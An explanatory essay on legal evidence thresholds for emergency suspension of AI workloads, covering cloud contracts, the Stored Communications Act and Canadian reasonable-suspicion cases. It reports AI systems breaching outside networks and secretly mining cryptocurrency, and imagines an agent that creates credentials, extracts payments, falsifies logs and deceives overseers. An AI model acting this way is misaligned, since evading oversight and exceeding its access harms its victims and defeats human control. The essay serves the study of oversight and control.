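# Evidentiary thresholds for emergency suspension of AI computing workloads

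## What it means to suspend an AI workload, and what a threshold must settle

An emergency suspension of an AI workload is a halt to a computing job, ordered because the AI system running in it may be dangerous, before anyone has proved that it is. A workload is a customer's job on data-centre hardware, such as training a model or running a group of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools and the internet). Suspension ranges from cutting the job's network access to stopping it outright, but whoever orders it must intend it to be reversible, which excludes deleting the model or permanently closing the customer's account. The evidentiary threshold is what someone must believe, and on what evidence, for the suspension to be lawful or for whoever ordered it to be safe from liability.

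Several companies usually stand between an AI system and the electricity it uses. A developer trains the model. A deployer, often a different company, builds a product or a set of agents on top of it. Some of these companies own data centres, but many rent from a compute provider, which rents out or operates hardware for other people's AI, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. Other deployers lease space in a colocation centre, where the operator supplies power and cooling to many tenants. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on cutting electricity to an AI system, points out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A dangerous system could therefore run in many more places, and smaller ones, than the few sites able to create it.

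AI systems have already got into other people's computers without anyone telling them to. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, describes two sets of incidents from 2026. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had entered outside companies' systems, after a vendor wrongly left the models with internet access. Fortune (2026) reported that a Chinese AI agent secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the developer was also testing the model. Suspension is harder when the system belongs to a customer and the only outsider who can stop it is the company renting out the chips.

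### The steps, from mild to severe

A provider worried about a job can start by throttling it, which means giving it fewer chips or less bandwidth. This does little beyond slowing the job. Cutting network access goes further, because the agents keep computing but can no longer reach anyone else's machines, and any live service the customer sells goes offline. The provider can also pause the job after saving its state, a copy of everything in memory, so that the job can later resume where it stopped. Stopping the job without that copy loses whatever the customer had not saved. Closing the whole facility also halts every other tenant's work.

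Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses by who would have to act, in a ladder of six rungs.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily cut the network or revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts or keys that no human knows about |
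| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on hardware outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel others to cut the network | Carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties must each block a path, under legal powers that fit badly or that nobody has tried |
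| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site going, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The ladder has no rung for a provider stopping one customer's job while everything else in the building keeps running. That step would fall somewhere between rungs 3 and 4, and it is probably the most useful way to halt a workload when the developer has no control over the system.

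Cutting the power becomes relevant only when the earlier steps fail, which Colgan and colleagues say could happen in four ways. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act, because the system is acting by itself. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people involved may not agree in time that the system has crossed the line. A threshold can help only with this last failure, since people who know in advance what evidence is enough have less to argue over. They add that a capable system could deliberately cause any of the four by deceiving or pressuring the people who would order the halt, or by feeding them false monitoring data. If the provider had to wait for the customer to confirm the problem, the customer would be an obvious target for such a system.

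The same paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly. If private companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court. The decision to suspend a workload in the first hours is therefore mostly up to companies.

Suspending a workload will not always work, however good the evidence. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful systems run across many computers, so they have no single plug to pull. Colgan and colleagues concede that if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, unplugging it is unlikely to help. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible.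 A suspension threshold is useful only if it can be met while control can still be regained, so the time needed to meet it matters.

### Five questions and four standards

Anyone drafting a threshold has to answer five questions. A rule that let a provider suspend a job whenever "there is a belief that it is dangerous" would answer almost none of them.

1. Who must hold the belief? It could be the engineer on shift, a senior officer of the company, a regulator or a judge.
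2. How strong must the belief be? The range runs from an honest hunch to near certainty.
3. What exactly must that person believe? "This job is breaking into other networks", "these agents are acting without instructions" and "this model could cause a catastrophe" are different claims, and the evidence for one can be overwhelming while there is none for another.
4. How grave must the harm be, and how soon must it be coming?
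5. Who checks the judgment afterwards, and how quickly?

A threshold must settle what has to be believed as well as how strongly, and the first can matter more. Colgan and colleagues use a definition of loss of control from the research institute RAND, under which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. They distinguish this from misuse by a human operator and from ordinary malfunction, because both of those have an owner whom someone can order to act. On a network monitor, though, a hacker using AI agents may look identical to AI agents hacking on their own. A rule that required evidence of loss of control would delay the suspension while investigators worked out which it was, even though the victims need the workload halted in either case.

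Reviewing a suspension afterwards can also make up for a low initial standard of evidence. A customer may be better off under a rule that lets the provider suspend a workload on weak evidence but requires an outside review within two days than under a strict rule that nobody enforces.

Four legal standards are the main candidates:

- A good-faith belief is an honest belief that the facts exist, which some courts also require to be reasonable.
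- Reasonable grounds to believe are an objective basis, in credible information, for believing that something is so, stronger than suspicion and weaker than proof that it is more likely than not.
- Probable cause is the US constitutional standard for arrests and search warrants, which the Supreme Court has described as a fair probability.
- Imminent danger is a standard about how soon and how severe the harm would be, and it needs a separate standard beside it for how sure one must be.

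Good-faith belief, reasonable grounds and probable cause all describe how strong a belief must be. Imminent danger describes the harm, so a legislature could combine it with any of the other three. None of the four specifies what the person must believe about the AI system, or who reviews the decision.

### The present default is contract

In most cases, the terms the customer accepted at sign-up set the threshold, and the three big providers word it differently. Lawmakers are still debating bills on the subject.

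Under its customer agreement of June 2026, AWS may suspend a customer immediately, giving notice at the same time, if it "reasonably determine[s]" that one of several conditions holds. These include that the customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party" and that it "could" harm AWS's systems or those of its other customers. This seems to be a fairly low bar, because AWS has to reasonably determine only that there is a risk.

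Google Cloud's terms allow both delayed and immediate suspension. If Google "becomes aware" that a customer is violating its acceptable-use policy, it asks the customer to fix the problem and may suspend after 24 hours if the customer has not. It may suspend immediately if it "reasonably believes" that this is needed to protect its services, its infrastructure or its other customers. For "suspected" unauthorised access to its services by a third party, suspicion is enough. Google may also suspend immediately when a customer breaches any of a list of restrictions. That list includes violating the acceptable-use policy, so customers do not seem to be entitled to the 24 hours. This ground has no belief wording and so requires an actual breach. Google Cloud's October 2025 terms had the same wording, and ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in contracts, shows that a September 2026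 revision altered payment and termination clauses but not this section.

Under its online services terms as of February 2025, Microsoft may suspend a customer for violating its acceptable-use policy, but "only to the extent reasonably necessary". It gives reasonable notice unless it "believes an immediate suspension is required". The terms don't expressly require that belief to be reasonable, which makes this the weakest wording of the three. But the belief only determines whether Microsoft can skip the notice, and the ground for suspension is still the violation itself.

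All of these clauses allow a provider to suspend a customer, but none requires it. Google's terms also expressly give outsiders no rights under the agreement, so an organisation whose network a customer's agents had entered could not use the contract to insist on a suspension. A provider that suspends the wrong customer faces little legal risk. AWS excludes liability for the unavailability of its services and may keep charging fees during a suspension. Google excludes liability for lost revenue and profits. Both cap most of their liability at about a year's fees. Fear of losing customers probably restrains providers more than the contract does. The largest AI developers may have different terms, because a separately signed agreement overrides Google's published terms.

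Providers mostly review their own suspensions. Google Cloud emails the owner of a suspended project with instructions for an appeal, and in help pages from late 2024 it committed to answering most appeals within two business days. A suspension can also become irreversible. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension, and AWS may end its service to a customer who has not fixed the problem within 30 days.

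A suspension in May 2026 gives some idea of how this works in practice. Railway hosts other people's software and has more than three million users, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). It ran part of its own system on Google Cloud. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), an automated action at Google wrongly suspended Railway's production account on the evening of 19 May, along with many other accounts and without warning. The report puts the suspension at 22:20 UTC, but its timeline has the first alarms at 22:10 and the cause identified at 22:19, so the suspension must have come slightly earlier.

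Railway filed an urgent ticket at 22:22 and regained access to its account at 22:29, but its machines were still off and its disks out of reach. The last disks were ready at 23:54, traffic began flowing again at 01:38, and Railway counts the outage as lasting about eight hours. Railway also had other customers' workloads on AWS and its own hardware. Those kept running, but the network located them through a directory on Google Cloud, and when the stored copies of that directory expired, nobody could reach the workloads either. Khanduri and De Arkland take responsibility for that design.

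InfoQ (2026) reported that Google had made no public statement about why it suspended the account, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google reasonably believed anything about Railway. If the action was automated, there may have been no person who held any belief at all. The case had no apparent connection with dangerous AI, but it shows that a reversible suspension can still be disruptive. Reversing the decision took minutes, but undoing its effects took most of the night. A training job that regularly saves its progress would probably recover more easily than a live service with millions of users.

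### The worked case

Standards are easier to compare when applied to the same facts. Suppose a customer runs AI agents on 4,000 rented accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computation.

- At hour 0 the provider's network monitoring flags connections from the job to dozens of unrelated organisations. The customer says that its logs are clean. The provider cannot read the model or its prompts, and so has only outside signs to go on.
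- At hour 6 one of the organisations confirms an intrusion.
- On day 3 a forensic report finds that the agents acted without instruction.
- A full evaluation of the model, to find out what it is capable of and inclined to do, would take three weeks.

In the Brown paper, Colgan and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity. Over several weeks, the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates extra credentials for itself and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, all while giving the firm false logs. So the customer in the worked case may also honestly report that its logs are clean and still be wrong.

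At hour 0 there are innocent explanations. The customer might have been hired to test its clients' security, or its agents might be collecting public web pages. The confirmed intrusion at hour 6 makes these much less likely, at least for one organisation, but it doesn't show whether a person directed the agents, a thief is using the customer's account, or the agents acted unprompted. That isn't known until the forensic report on day 3. Even then, nobody knows whether the model would do the same thing elsewhere or do something worse. The three-week evaluation is meant to test this.

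The three contracts lead to different results on the same facts. AWS could probably suspend at hour 0, since its clause covers security risks to "any third party" and unexplained connections to dozens of strangers look like such a risk. Google's clause on immediate protection covers only Google and its customers, so its use would depend largely on whether any of those strangers was a Google customer. If Google suspected that an intruder had taken over the account, it could act at hour 0 on suspicion alone. If it instead treated the matter as a policy violation discovered at hour 6 and allowed the usual 24 hours, the agents could run until hour 30. Microsoft forbids customers even "to try to gain unauthorized access" to a network, so a failed attempt would count. But Microsoft would still have to conclude that an attempt had taken place, and before hour 6 it would have little evidence besides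 the pattern of connections.

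## Good-faith belief: the emergency disclosure rule of the Stored Communications Act

US law already lets private companies hand over customer data if they believe in good faith that there is an emergency. The Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 as part of a wider law on electronic privacy, limits what phone, email and cloud companies may reveal about their customers, but makes an exception for emergencies. Congress first required a reasonable belief, then lowered the standard to good faith, and judges had to work out what difference that made.

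### What the Act forbids and what the exceptions permit

Under 18 U.S.C. 2702, as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010), a company that offers communication services to the public may not knowingly reveal the contents of the messages it stores. A similar ban applies to remote computing services, which store or process data for customers. Neither kind of company may knowingly give the government other information about a customer, such as a name, a call log or a phone's location. There are exceptions for cases such as the customer's consent and the protection of the provider's own rights or property. The two emergency exceptions are subsection (b)(8), for message contents, and subsection (c)(4), for customer records. They now set the same conditions:

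- The provider may disclose only to a "governmental entity", which includes public bodies other than the police.
- It must believe "in good faith" that there is an emergency.
- The emergency must involve "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person". Damage to property does not count, however large.
- The emergency must require disclosure "without delay", so a real danger is not enough if the information could safely wait for a warrant.
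- The information must relate to the emergency.

The good-faith wording applies to the emergency, the danger and the need for speed, so a provider that is honestly wrong about any of them may still have acted lawfully. Under both exceptions the provider "may" disclose but doesn't have to, and if it refuses, police need a warrant or some other legal order.

Companies that rent out computing power probably count as remote computing services. If so, the Act already governs what the provider in the worked case could tell the authorities about its customer. The provider could share connection records more easily with the organisations that the agents were contacting than with the government, because the ban on disclosing customer records covers only disclosures to governmental entities. Section 2702 has no rule about suspending the customer.

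### How Congress lowered the standard

The emergency exception dates from the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001. Congress rewrote it for message contents in the Homeland Security Act of 2002, and later for customer records.

| In force | Message contents | Customer records |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2001 | Provider "reasonably believes" that an emergency involving "immediate danger" requires disclosure without delay | Provider "reasonably believes" that an emergency involving "immediate danger" justifies disclosure |
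| From January 2003 | Provider "in good faith, believes" that an emergency involving danger requires disclosure without delay | No change |
| From March 2006 | No change to the standard of belief | Same standard as for message contents |

For about three years, a provider needed a weaker belief to disclose the text of a customer's emails than to disclose the customer's address. The 2006 amendment removed this mismatch and made one condition for disclosing customer records stricter. The emergency now had to require disclosure without delay, whereas before it only had to justify disclosure. Counsel Stack's legal database page *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* lists amendments through 2018 and shows no change to the emergency wording after 2006.

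Internet companies had asked for the lower standard. At a February 2002 hearing, printed as the House Judiciary Committee's *Cyber Security Enhancement Act of 2001* (2002), Clint Smith, speaking for a trade association of internet providers, described a chat-room user who claims to be in fourth grade and plans to blow up his school on 15 March, more than a month away. The provider would have to decide whether a danger that far off was "immediate", and whether it was reasonable to believe that a child could get hold of a bomb. Smith thought the police should make both judgments. In his written testimony, he added that a "reasonable" standard might oblige a provider to research a threat before reporting it. Susan Koeppen, a Microsoft lawyer, wanted providers to be able to decide promptly without expecting a lawsuit over every decision.

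The House Judiciary Committee agreed, and explained why in *House Report 107-497* (2002). It imagined someone sending a friend an undated email about a coming terrorist attack. The danger would be clear, but the provider could not know whether the attack was due tomorrow or in a year. The committee also thought that "immediate" added little, because the provider would still have to believe that there was an emergency and that disclosure could not wait.

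The committee relaxed the rule for providers on the understanding that the police would have to meet a stricter one. It insisted that an officer who told a provider there was an emergency would still need a reasonable belief that there was one. If the officer lied, the courts could exclude the resulting evidence from a trial.

Critics doubted that the exception worked as intended. Alan Davidson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told the hearing that police were increasingly approaching providers, saying that lives were in danger and asking for data. Providers did not usually discover the emergencies themselves and call the police. Small providers had few lawyers to assess these requests, and nobody wanted to refuse one in the months after the September 11 attacks. Davidson warned that the new wording would cover even an unreasonable belief. He asked Congress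 to consider having customers notified afterwards and, at a minimum, to require reports on how often the government used the exception. Representative Bobby Scott was not convinced that anyone had justified loosening a standard that Congress had set only four months earlier.

Law professor Ramasastry (2002), in *The Cyber Security Enhancement Act's "Good Faith Disclosure" Exception*, suggested that it might be fair to spare a provider from liability if it acted in good faith, but that the provider should still have to act reasonably when deciding whether to disclose. A suspension law could likewise make a suspension lawful only when based on a reasonable belief, while barring damages against a provider that made an honest mistake. An unreasonable suspension would then need some other consequence, such as an order to restore the workload, or providers would have little reason to meet the reasonableness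 standard.

The critics eventually got part of what they wanted. Since 2006, the Attorney General has had to report to Congress every year on emergency disclosures to the Justice Department. In 2010, this duty covered message contents but not customer records, and it did not cover disclosures to state and local police. Congress extended the duty in 2015. The 2010 text did not require anyone to tell the customer.

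### Alexander v. Verizon

*Matthew Edward Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services, L.L.C.* (2017), a case that arose from a house fire, is the fullest judicial treatment of the exception. Judge Elrod wrote the decision for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

A fire broke out at about 6:30 one morning in August 2014 at the home of Illie Ray and Christine Nixon in West Monroe, Louisiana. The Nixons put it out themselves and called the police at about 8:45 to report arson. They told Detective Gary Gilley that they suspected Matthew Alexander, a former employee who had once sued Mr Nixon's company, and gave him Alexander's mobile number.

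Gilley phoned Verizon at 3 p.m. and spoke to an employee named Andrea Cole. He told her he was investigating a fire discovered at 6:30 that morning and that the owner of the number was his main lead. He said he needed to know where the owner had been that day, but not where the owner was now. Cole replied that the situation seemed to meet Verizon's guidelines and sent him an "Emergency Situation Disclosure" form.

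Gilley ticked "yes" on the form to the question of whether the request potentially involved a danger of death or serious physical injury that required the information to be released immediately. He wrote that someone had set a house on fire "with victims inside". He gave his name, title, badge number and contact details, and signed to certify that his answers were true and that Verizon could rely on them. At about 4:15 p.m., Verizon sent him the subscriber's identity and three days of location, call and text-message records, without the contents of any messages.

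Police arrested Alexander, and prosecutors charged him with aggravated arson and two counts of attempted murder. A state judge then barred the phone records from the criminal case, finding that no emergency justified obtaining them without a warrant. Alexander, representing himself, sued Verizon for $5 million.

Verizon had two protections, and each depended on good faith. Section 2703(e) bars suits against a provider for disclosing information as the Act authorises. The emergency exception authorises disclosure only if the provider believes in good faith that there is an emergency. Section 2707(e) gives a provider that relied in good faith on an authorisation a complete defence to any civil or criminal action under the Act "or any other law". Elrod described this as a second layer of good faith around the first. This defence presumably matters most when a provider honestly misjudges whether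 the exception applies, for example because the recipient turns out not to be a governmental entity.

The Fifth Circuit held that the test for both layers was whether Verizon's conduct was objectively reasonable, and found that it was. Verizon had released the records only after an identified officer certified in writing that lives were in danger. Verizon "was not required to verify" his certification.

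Alexander argued that the phone call should have made Verizon suspicious. The fire had been out for hours, and a detective trying to prevent another attack would presumably want to know where the suspect was now. Elrod answered that these facts did not rule out an emergency, since an arsonist might still be at large. She also thought the situation could have changed between the call and the form, but this answer is rather weak because nothing in the form indicated a change. Still, the court let a signed statement outweigh fairly clear signs that the request was for an ordinary investigation.

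Although the state judge found no emergency, Verizon was not liable for acting as though there were one. It won before trial, on a motion to dismiss in which the court accepted Alexander's version of the facts. The early dismissal matters because a defence that succeeds only after years of litigation would do little to encourage companies to act quickly.

Two other courts reached similar results on stronger facts. In Registe v. State, a 2012 Georgia case that Elrod cites, police told a phone company that its records could help identify a suspect in a double homicide committed within the previous day. They said the suspect was still at large and an immediate danger. The court found that the company had acted in good faith.

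Midpage's case summary *United States v. Gilliam* (2016) describes a Maryland investigation into a missing girl. A police corporal learned from the girl's foster mother, biological mother and social worker that a man might be forcing her into prostitution, and Sprint gave the corporal the live location of the man's phone. The man argued that there had been time to get a warrant. The federal appeals court in New York held that the girl's situation was an emergency and that Sprint had acted in good faith. In all three cases the company acted on what police told it, so none of them settles how much evidence a company would need if it reported an emergency itself.

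### Honest, reasonable or both

The Act does not define good faith. Elrod found that only three other federal appeals courts had interpreted the section 2707(e) defence. Two supported an objective test of whether the reliance was reasonable. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, required an objective and a subjective element. In Sams v. Yahoo! (2013), it held that a provider may rely on a subpoena that looks valid and shows no sign of irregularity, unless the provider actually knows the subpoena is invalid.

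Elrod argued that the combined test no longer had a legal basis. Judges had borrowed it from lawsuits against public officials, who once had to show that their belief was both sincere and reasonable, but the Supreme Court had since made that test purely objective. She also thought an objective test struck the right balance between giving customers a remedy and keeping companies willing to help in emergencies.

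None of these appeals courts adopted a purely subjective test, under which honesty alone would be enough, though Davidson and Ramasastry feared the 2002 wording meant this. The readings give different results when a belief is honest or reasonable but not both.

| Provider's state of mind | Subjective test | Objective test | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and reasonable | Protected | Protected | Protected |
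| Honest but unreasonable | Protected | Liable | Liable |
| Has good grounds on paper but does not believe them | Liable | Protected | Liable |

The committee had described the 2002 amendment as a change from "reasonable" to "good faith". The Fifth Circuit in effect restored the reasonableness requirement, and Elrod did not discuss the amendment. In practice, providers still kept most of what they had asked for. Smith had worried that they would have to research a threat before reporting it, but the Fifth Circuit's standard required no research from Verizon, at least once it had an officer's certified statement.

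The last row of the table may be the most important for suspensions. A provider with a commercial reason to stop a customer's job, such as competition or an unpaid debt, might use a plausible security alarm as a pretext. An objective test would allow this if the alarm looked convincing enough. The word "believes" might still rule it out, since a provider that privately thought the alarm was false would not believe in the danger, but that is less certain after Alexander. A combined test would clearly rule it out, although the customer would have to prove what the provider's staff really thought.

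Automation causes the opposite difficulty. If software alone decides on a suspension, as may have happened to Railway, a court applying a subjective test has no belief to examine. Under an objective test, the court could at least ask whether the signals that triggered the suspension would have justified a sensible person in ordering it.

### Emergency requests in practice

The worst documented abuse of emergency requests happened mostly under the stricter wording. Fine (2010) told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that between March 2003 and November 2006, a unit at FBI headquarters obtained phone records by sending three phone companies at least 722 "exigent letters" covering more than 2,000 numbers. Most of the letters cited urgent circumstances and promised that a subpoena was on its way. Often there was no emergency, and in most cases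 nobody had asked for a subpoena.

The companies had staff working inside the FBI unit's offices with access to their employers' databases, an arrangement a senior FBI official compared to "having the ATM in your living room". Sometimes these employees drafted the letters for agents to sign. Agents also asked for records on at least 3,500 numbers by email, by phone and on post-it notes. In what the FBI and the companies called "sneak peeks", company employees checked a number and described the records to an agent, or let the agent read them on the screen. Some sneak peeks were for leak and fugitive investigations that did not qualify as emergencies under the Act.

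Until March 2006, the exception for customer records still required a reasonable belief in an immediate danger. That wording didn't stop phone company employees from handing over records on the basis of a post-it note, and slightly different wording seems unlikely to have changed their behavior. The lack of paperwork probably mattered more, because nobody can test a claim of good faith afterwards without a record from the time. Fine's office could not reliably establish how many sneak peeks there had been, or what the companies "were told or believed" about the reasons for them.

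Verizon's form at least recorded who made the request, what he claimed and what the company knew when it acted. A compute provider that suspends a workload could write a similar record in a few minutes, listing the signals it saw, what its staff concluded from them and who made the decision.

Another problem is that criminals now forge emergency requests, because companies are supposed to answer them quickly and without a judge's order. KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a security news site, described a British 14-year-old who in April 2021 offered to obtain data from Apple, Snapchat and Google with fake requests, for $100 to $250 each. According to Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* (2022), Discord, Apple and Meta had all complied with forgeries. The United States has about 18,000 police organisations, so a company can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar officer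 is real.

Many of the forgers use hacked police email accounts. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests Impacts US-Based* (2024), a November warning to companies, noted an increase in criminals discussing the method online. One seller claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries. Another offered, for $100, to teach people how to write the requests. Some forgers warned that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered immediately. PayPal had refused a forged request that cited a child-trafficking investigation and gave a case number.

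The FBI advised companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, and to check that the legal codes in a request fitted the country it supposedly came from. It told suspicious companies to contact both the sender and the authority the sender claimed to represent. Contacting the authority is more important, because a reply to a hacked account reaches only the hacker. As KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported, the FBI also urged police departments and governments to secure their email systems better.

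Forgeries continued in 2025, when someone posing as a Florida police officer emailed the internet and cable company Charter Communications, TechSpot reported, citing a Wired investigation. Within minutes, Charter handed over a New York gamer's name, home address, phone numbers and email address. A member of a group that sells such information claimed responsibility and told Wired that similar tricks had worked on Apple and Amazon.

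Phone calls are not a safe way to verify a request either, unless the company looks up the number itself. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), which covers scams against the general public, warns that impostors often spoof government agencies' real phone numbers. The FBI received nearly 61,000 complaints about impersonation of officials between January 2025 and July 2026.

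Under the Fifth Circuit's rule, companies need not verify an officer's certified statement, but the FBI recommends that they think critically about every request and check the suspicious ones. If a forger used a genuine police account to deceive a company, the company would probably keep its legal protection because the request would show no obvious irregularity, and the customer would bear the harm.

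Someone might forge a request to suspend a workload as an easy way to take a competitor offline. This would be less dangerous than a forged request for data in one respect. A customer will notice within minutes that its job has stopped and can complain while the provider checks, whereas it may never learn that a company has given away its data.

### From handing over data to stopping a job

Disclosure of a customer's messages can't be undone. After Fine's office exposed the exigent letters, the FBI deleted the records for nearly 20 percent of the numbers listed in those letters and in its later attempts to legalise them, but agents had already had years to use those records. A provider can restart a paused job, though usually with some loss. If good faith is enough for an irreversible disclosure, there is a reasonable argument that it should be enough for a mostly reversible suspension.

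The argument is weaker than it looks, because a wrongful suspension can do more damage while it lasts than a wrongful disclosure. Verizon's disclosure had serious consequences for one man but left everyone's phone service running, while Google's suspension of Railway interrupted service for Railway and its customers. A closer comparison would be an emergency rule that let Verizon cut off Alexander's phone, but the Act has no such rule.

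The two situations also involve different harms. The emergency exceptions cover only death and serious physical injury, whereas AI agents that break into company networks may steal data or money without physically endangering anyone. Some attacks would qualify. At the 2002 hearing, John Malcolm of the Justice Department gave the example of a hacker who shuts down a town's phone service, so that people needing urgent medical care can't reach an ambulance. But a provider would need to know a good deal about the victims to tell whether an intrusion could cause death or serious injury.

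Another clause of the same 2002 bill, on emergency surveillance, avoided the problem. Investigators can sometimes begin recording which numbers or addresses a line communicates with before they have a court order. The bill added "an ongoing attack on a protected computer" to the emergencies that allow this, even without danger to life, provided the attack was a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. A suspension law could use the same trigger for network intrusions and keep the good-faith belief standard, but it would need different wording for a model that had not yet attacked anything.

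Perhaps the biggest difference is who learns of the threat first. Congress seems to have pictured a provider that discovers a threat and calls the police, like the one in Smith's chat-room story. In the court cases, officers always came to the provider. An officer's statement makes the provider's belief look reasonable, and the officer must meet a stricter standard and risks losing the evidence by lying. A compute provider watching its own network would often have no officer to rely on. If it could suspend workloads on good faith alone, nobody in the process would need a reasonable belief, and the safeguard that the House committee pointed to in 2002 would be missing. The objective reading partly replaces that safeguard. A quick outside review could replace more of it, particularly if the provider had to submit the record it made when it acted.

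Verizon's disclosure would have been illegal without the emergency exception, whereas the big cloud providers' contracts already let them suspend customers at little legal risk. A statutory good-faith defence to claims under "any other law" would therefore mainly help providers whose large customers have negotiated stricter terms, or those facing claims from people who never signed the contract, such as the users of a customer's service. Like the Act and the contracts, it would permit action without requiring it.

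### The worked case under a good-faith standard

At hour 0 the provider has only the unexplained connections and the customer's denial. On a purely subjective reading of the rule, the provider may suspend the job as soon as the responsible employee honestly believes that it is attacking other networks. Another employee might honestly conclude from the same traffic that the agents were collecting web pages, so whether the rule permitted the suspension would depend on who was on shift.

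On an objective reading, the result at hour 0 depends heavily on what the provider must believe. The traffic probably supports a reasonable belief that there is a danger of intrusion, but it is much weaker support for a belief that an intrusion has happened. The customer's denial deserves some weight, but it is based only on the customer's own logs, and Alexander does not support treating an informal assurance from an interested party like an officer's certified statement.

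If the law copied the Act's wording, the provider would also need to believe that someone could die or suffer serious injury. It could find out within minutes who owns the addresses the agents are contacting. If the owners included several hospitals or an ambulance dispatcher, that might be enough to support the belief. If they were all retailers and law firms, the provider could not lawfully suspend the workload under this wording, even if it was sure that the agents were breaking in.

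By hour 6 one organisation has confirmed an intrusion, and the provider has something closer to Gilley's form. It could ask the victim for a signed statement with a name, the time of the intrusion and the addresses involved. Unlike Verizon, it could also compare those details with its own traffic records. That would catch most impostors without much delay. If the details matched, a belief that the workload is the source of the intrusion would be honest and reasonable under any of the courts' tests. The requirement of danger to life would still be an obstacle unless the victim was an organisation like a hospital.

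The forensic report on day 3 adds little support for this belief, since the provider had enough evidence to suspend at hour 6 whether or not a person was directing the agents. The report would matter only if the law required a belief that the AI system was acting without instructions. The provider would then have had to guess at hour 6, and might well have failed an objective test. A good-faith standard never requires the three-week evaluation, because the provider does not have to know what else the model might do.

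By day 3, the provider also has to justify keeping the job suspended. Suppose the forensic report had traced the intrusion to a different customer with a similar network address. Continuing the suspension would then be unreasonable, even though the provider had good reason to start it. The Act offers no model for this, because a disclosure happens once, and the courts asked only what Verizon and Sprint knew when they made it. A suspension can last for weeks, so a good-faith rule for AI workloads would have to require the provider to reconsider its belief as new evidence arrived.

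## Reasonable suspicion and reasonable grounds to believe

In Alexander v. Verizon, the Fifth Circuit read a requirement of reasonableness into a statute that mentions only good faith. Many laws on police and regulatory powers state that requirement explicitly, as either reasonable suspicion or reasonable grounds to believe. Reasonable suspicion, the weaker standard, requires specific facts that show a real possibility.

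### Suspicion

The American version comes from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). A Cleveland detective watched two men repeatedly walk past the same shop, peer through the window and confer on the corner. He suspected that they were planning a robbery but did not have grounds for an arrest. He stopped them and a third man, patted down their clothes and found two guns. The US Supreme Court upheld the search, partly because an officer who must act swiftly on what he sees has no time to get a warrant. But it required officers to point to "specific and articulable facts" that would persuade a person of reasonable caution. A hunch was not enough, and neither was good faith, because people would then have only as much protection as the police chose to give them.

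The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Chehil* (2013) explains how individually innocent facts can add up to reasonable suspicion. In November 2005, police in Halifax went through the passenger list of an overnight flight from Vancouver. Mandeep Chehil was travelling alone with one checked bag. He had been one of the last passengers to buy a ticket, and had paid cash for a one-way fare. In the officers' experience, drug couriers often travelled like this. The officers lined up his bag with nine others and walked a sniffer dog past them. The dog sat down, its signal for drugs, at Chehil's bag and then at a cooler next to it. Police found three kilograms of cocaine in the bag and no drugs in the cooler.

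The trial judge excluded the evidence, finding only the cash payment suspicious and faulting the police for not exploring innocent explanations for the rest. Justice Karakatsanis, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, disagreed and held that judges must assess the facts together. Reasonable suspicion concerns possibility rather than probability, so an innocent explanation can remain open, and police will sometimes reasonably suspect innocent people. Police must consider any facts they know that favour the suspect, but they have no duty to look for more.

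A suspicion must still be about a particular person. Facts that fit many innocent travellers support only what the court called a "generalized" suspicion, which is not enough. Courts also don't have to defer to an officer's experience. If the link between the facts and a crime isn't obvious, the prosecution must prove that link, for example with statistics or evidence about the officer's training.

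The Supreme Court of Canada accepted this low standard because a dog's sniff is a minor intrusion and a well-trained dog is usually right. To arrest Chehil, the police needed reasonable grounds to believe that he had committed an offence. They had those grounds only once they added the dog's reaction to what they already knew.

### Belief

The same court had defined the higher standard in Mugesera v. Canada (2005). Léon Mugesera, a Rwandan politician, gave a speech in November 1992 that called for the killing of Tutsi and of his political opponents. He later moved to Canada, where immigration law excluded people if there were reasonable grounds to believe they had committed a crime against humanity. The court held that this standard required more than mere suspicion but less than proof on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary standard in civil cases. The belief needed an objective basis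 in compelling and credible information. The court found that the evidence met this standard and upheld Mugesera's deportation.

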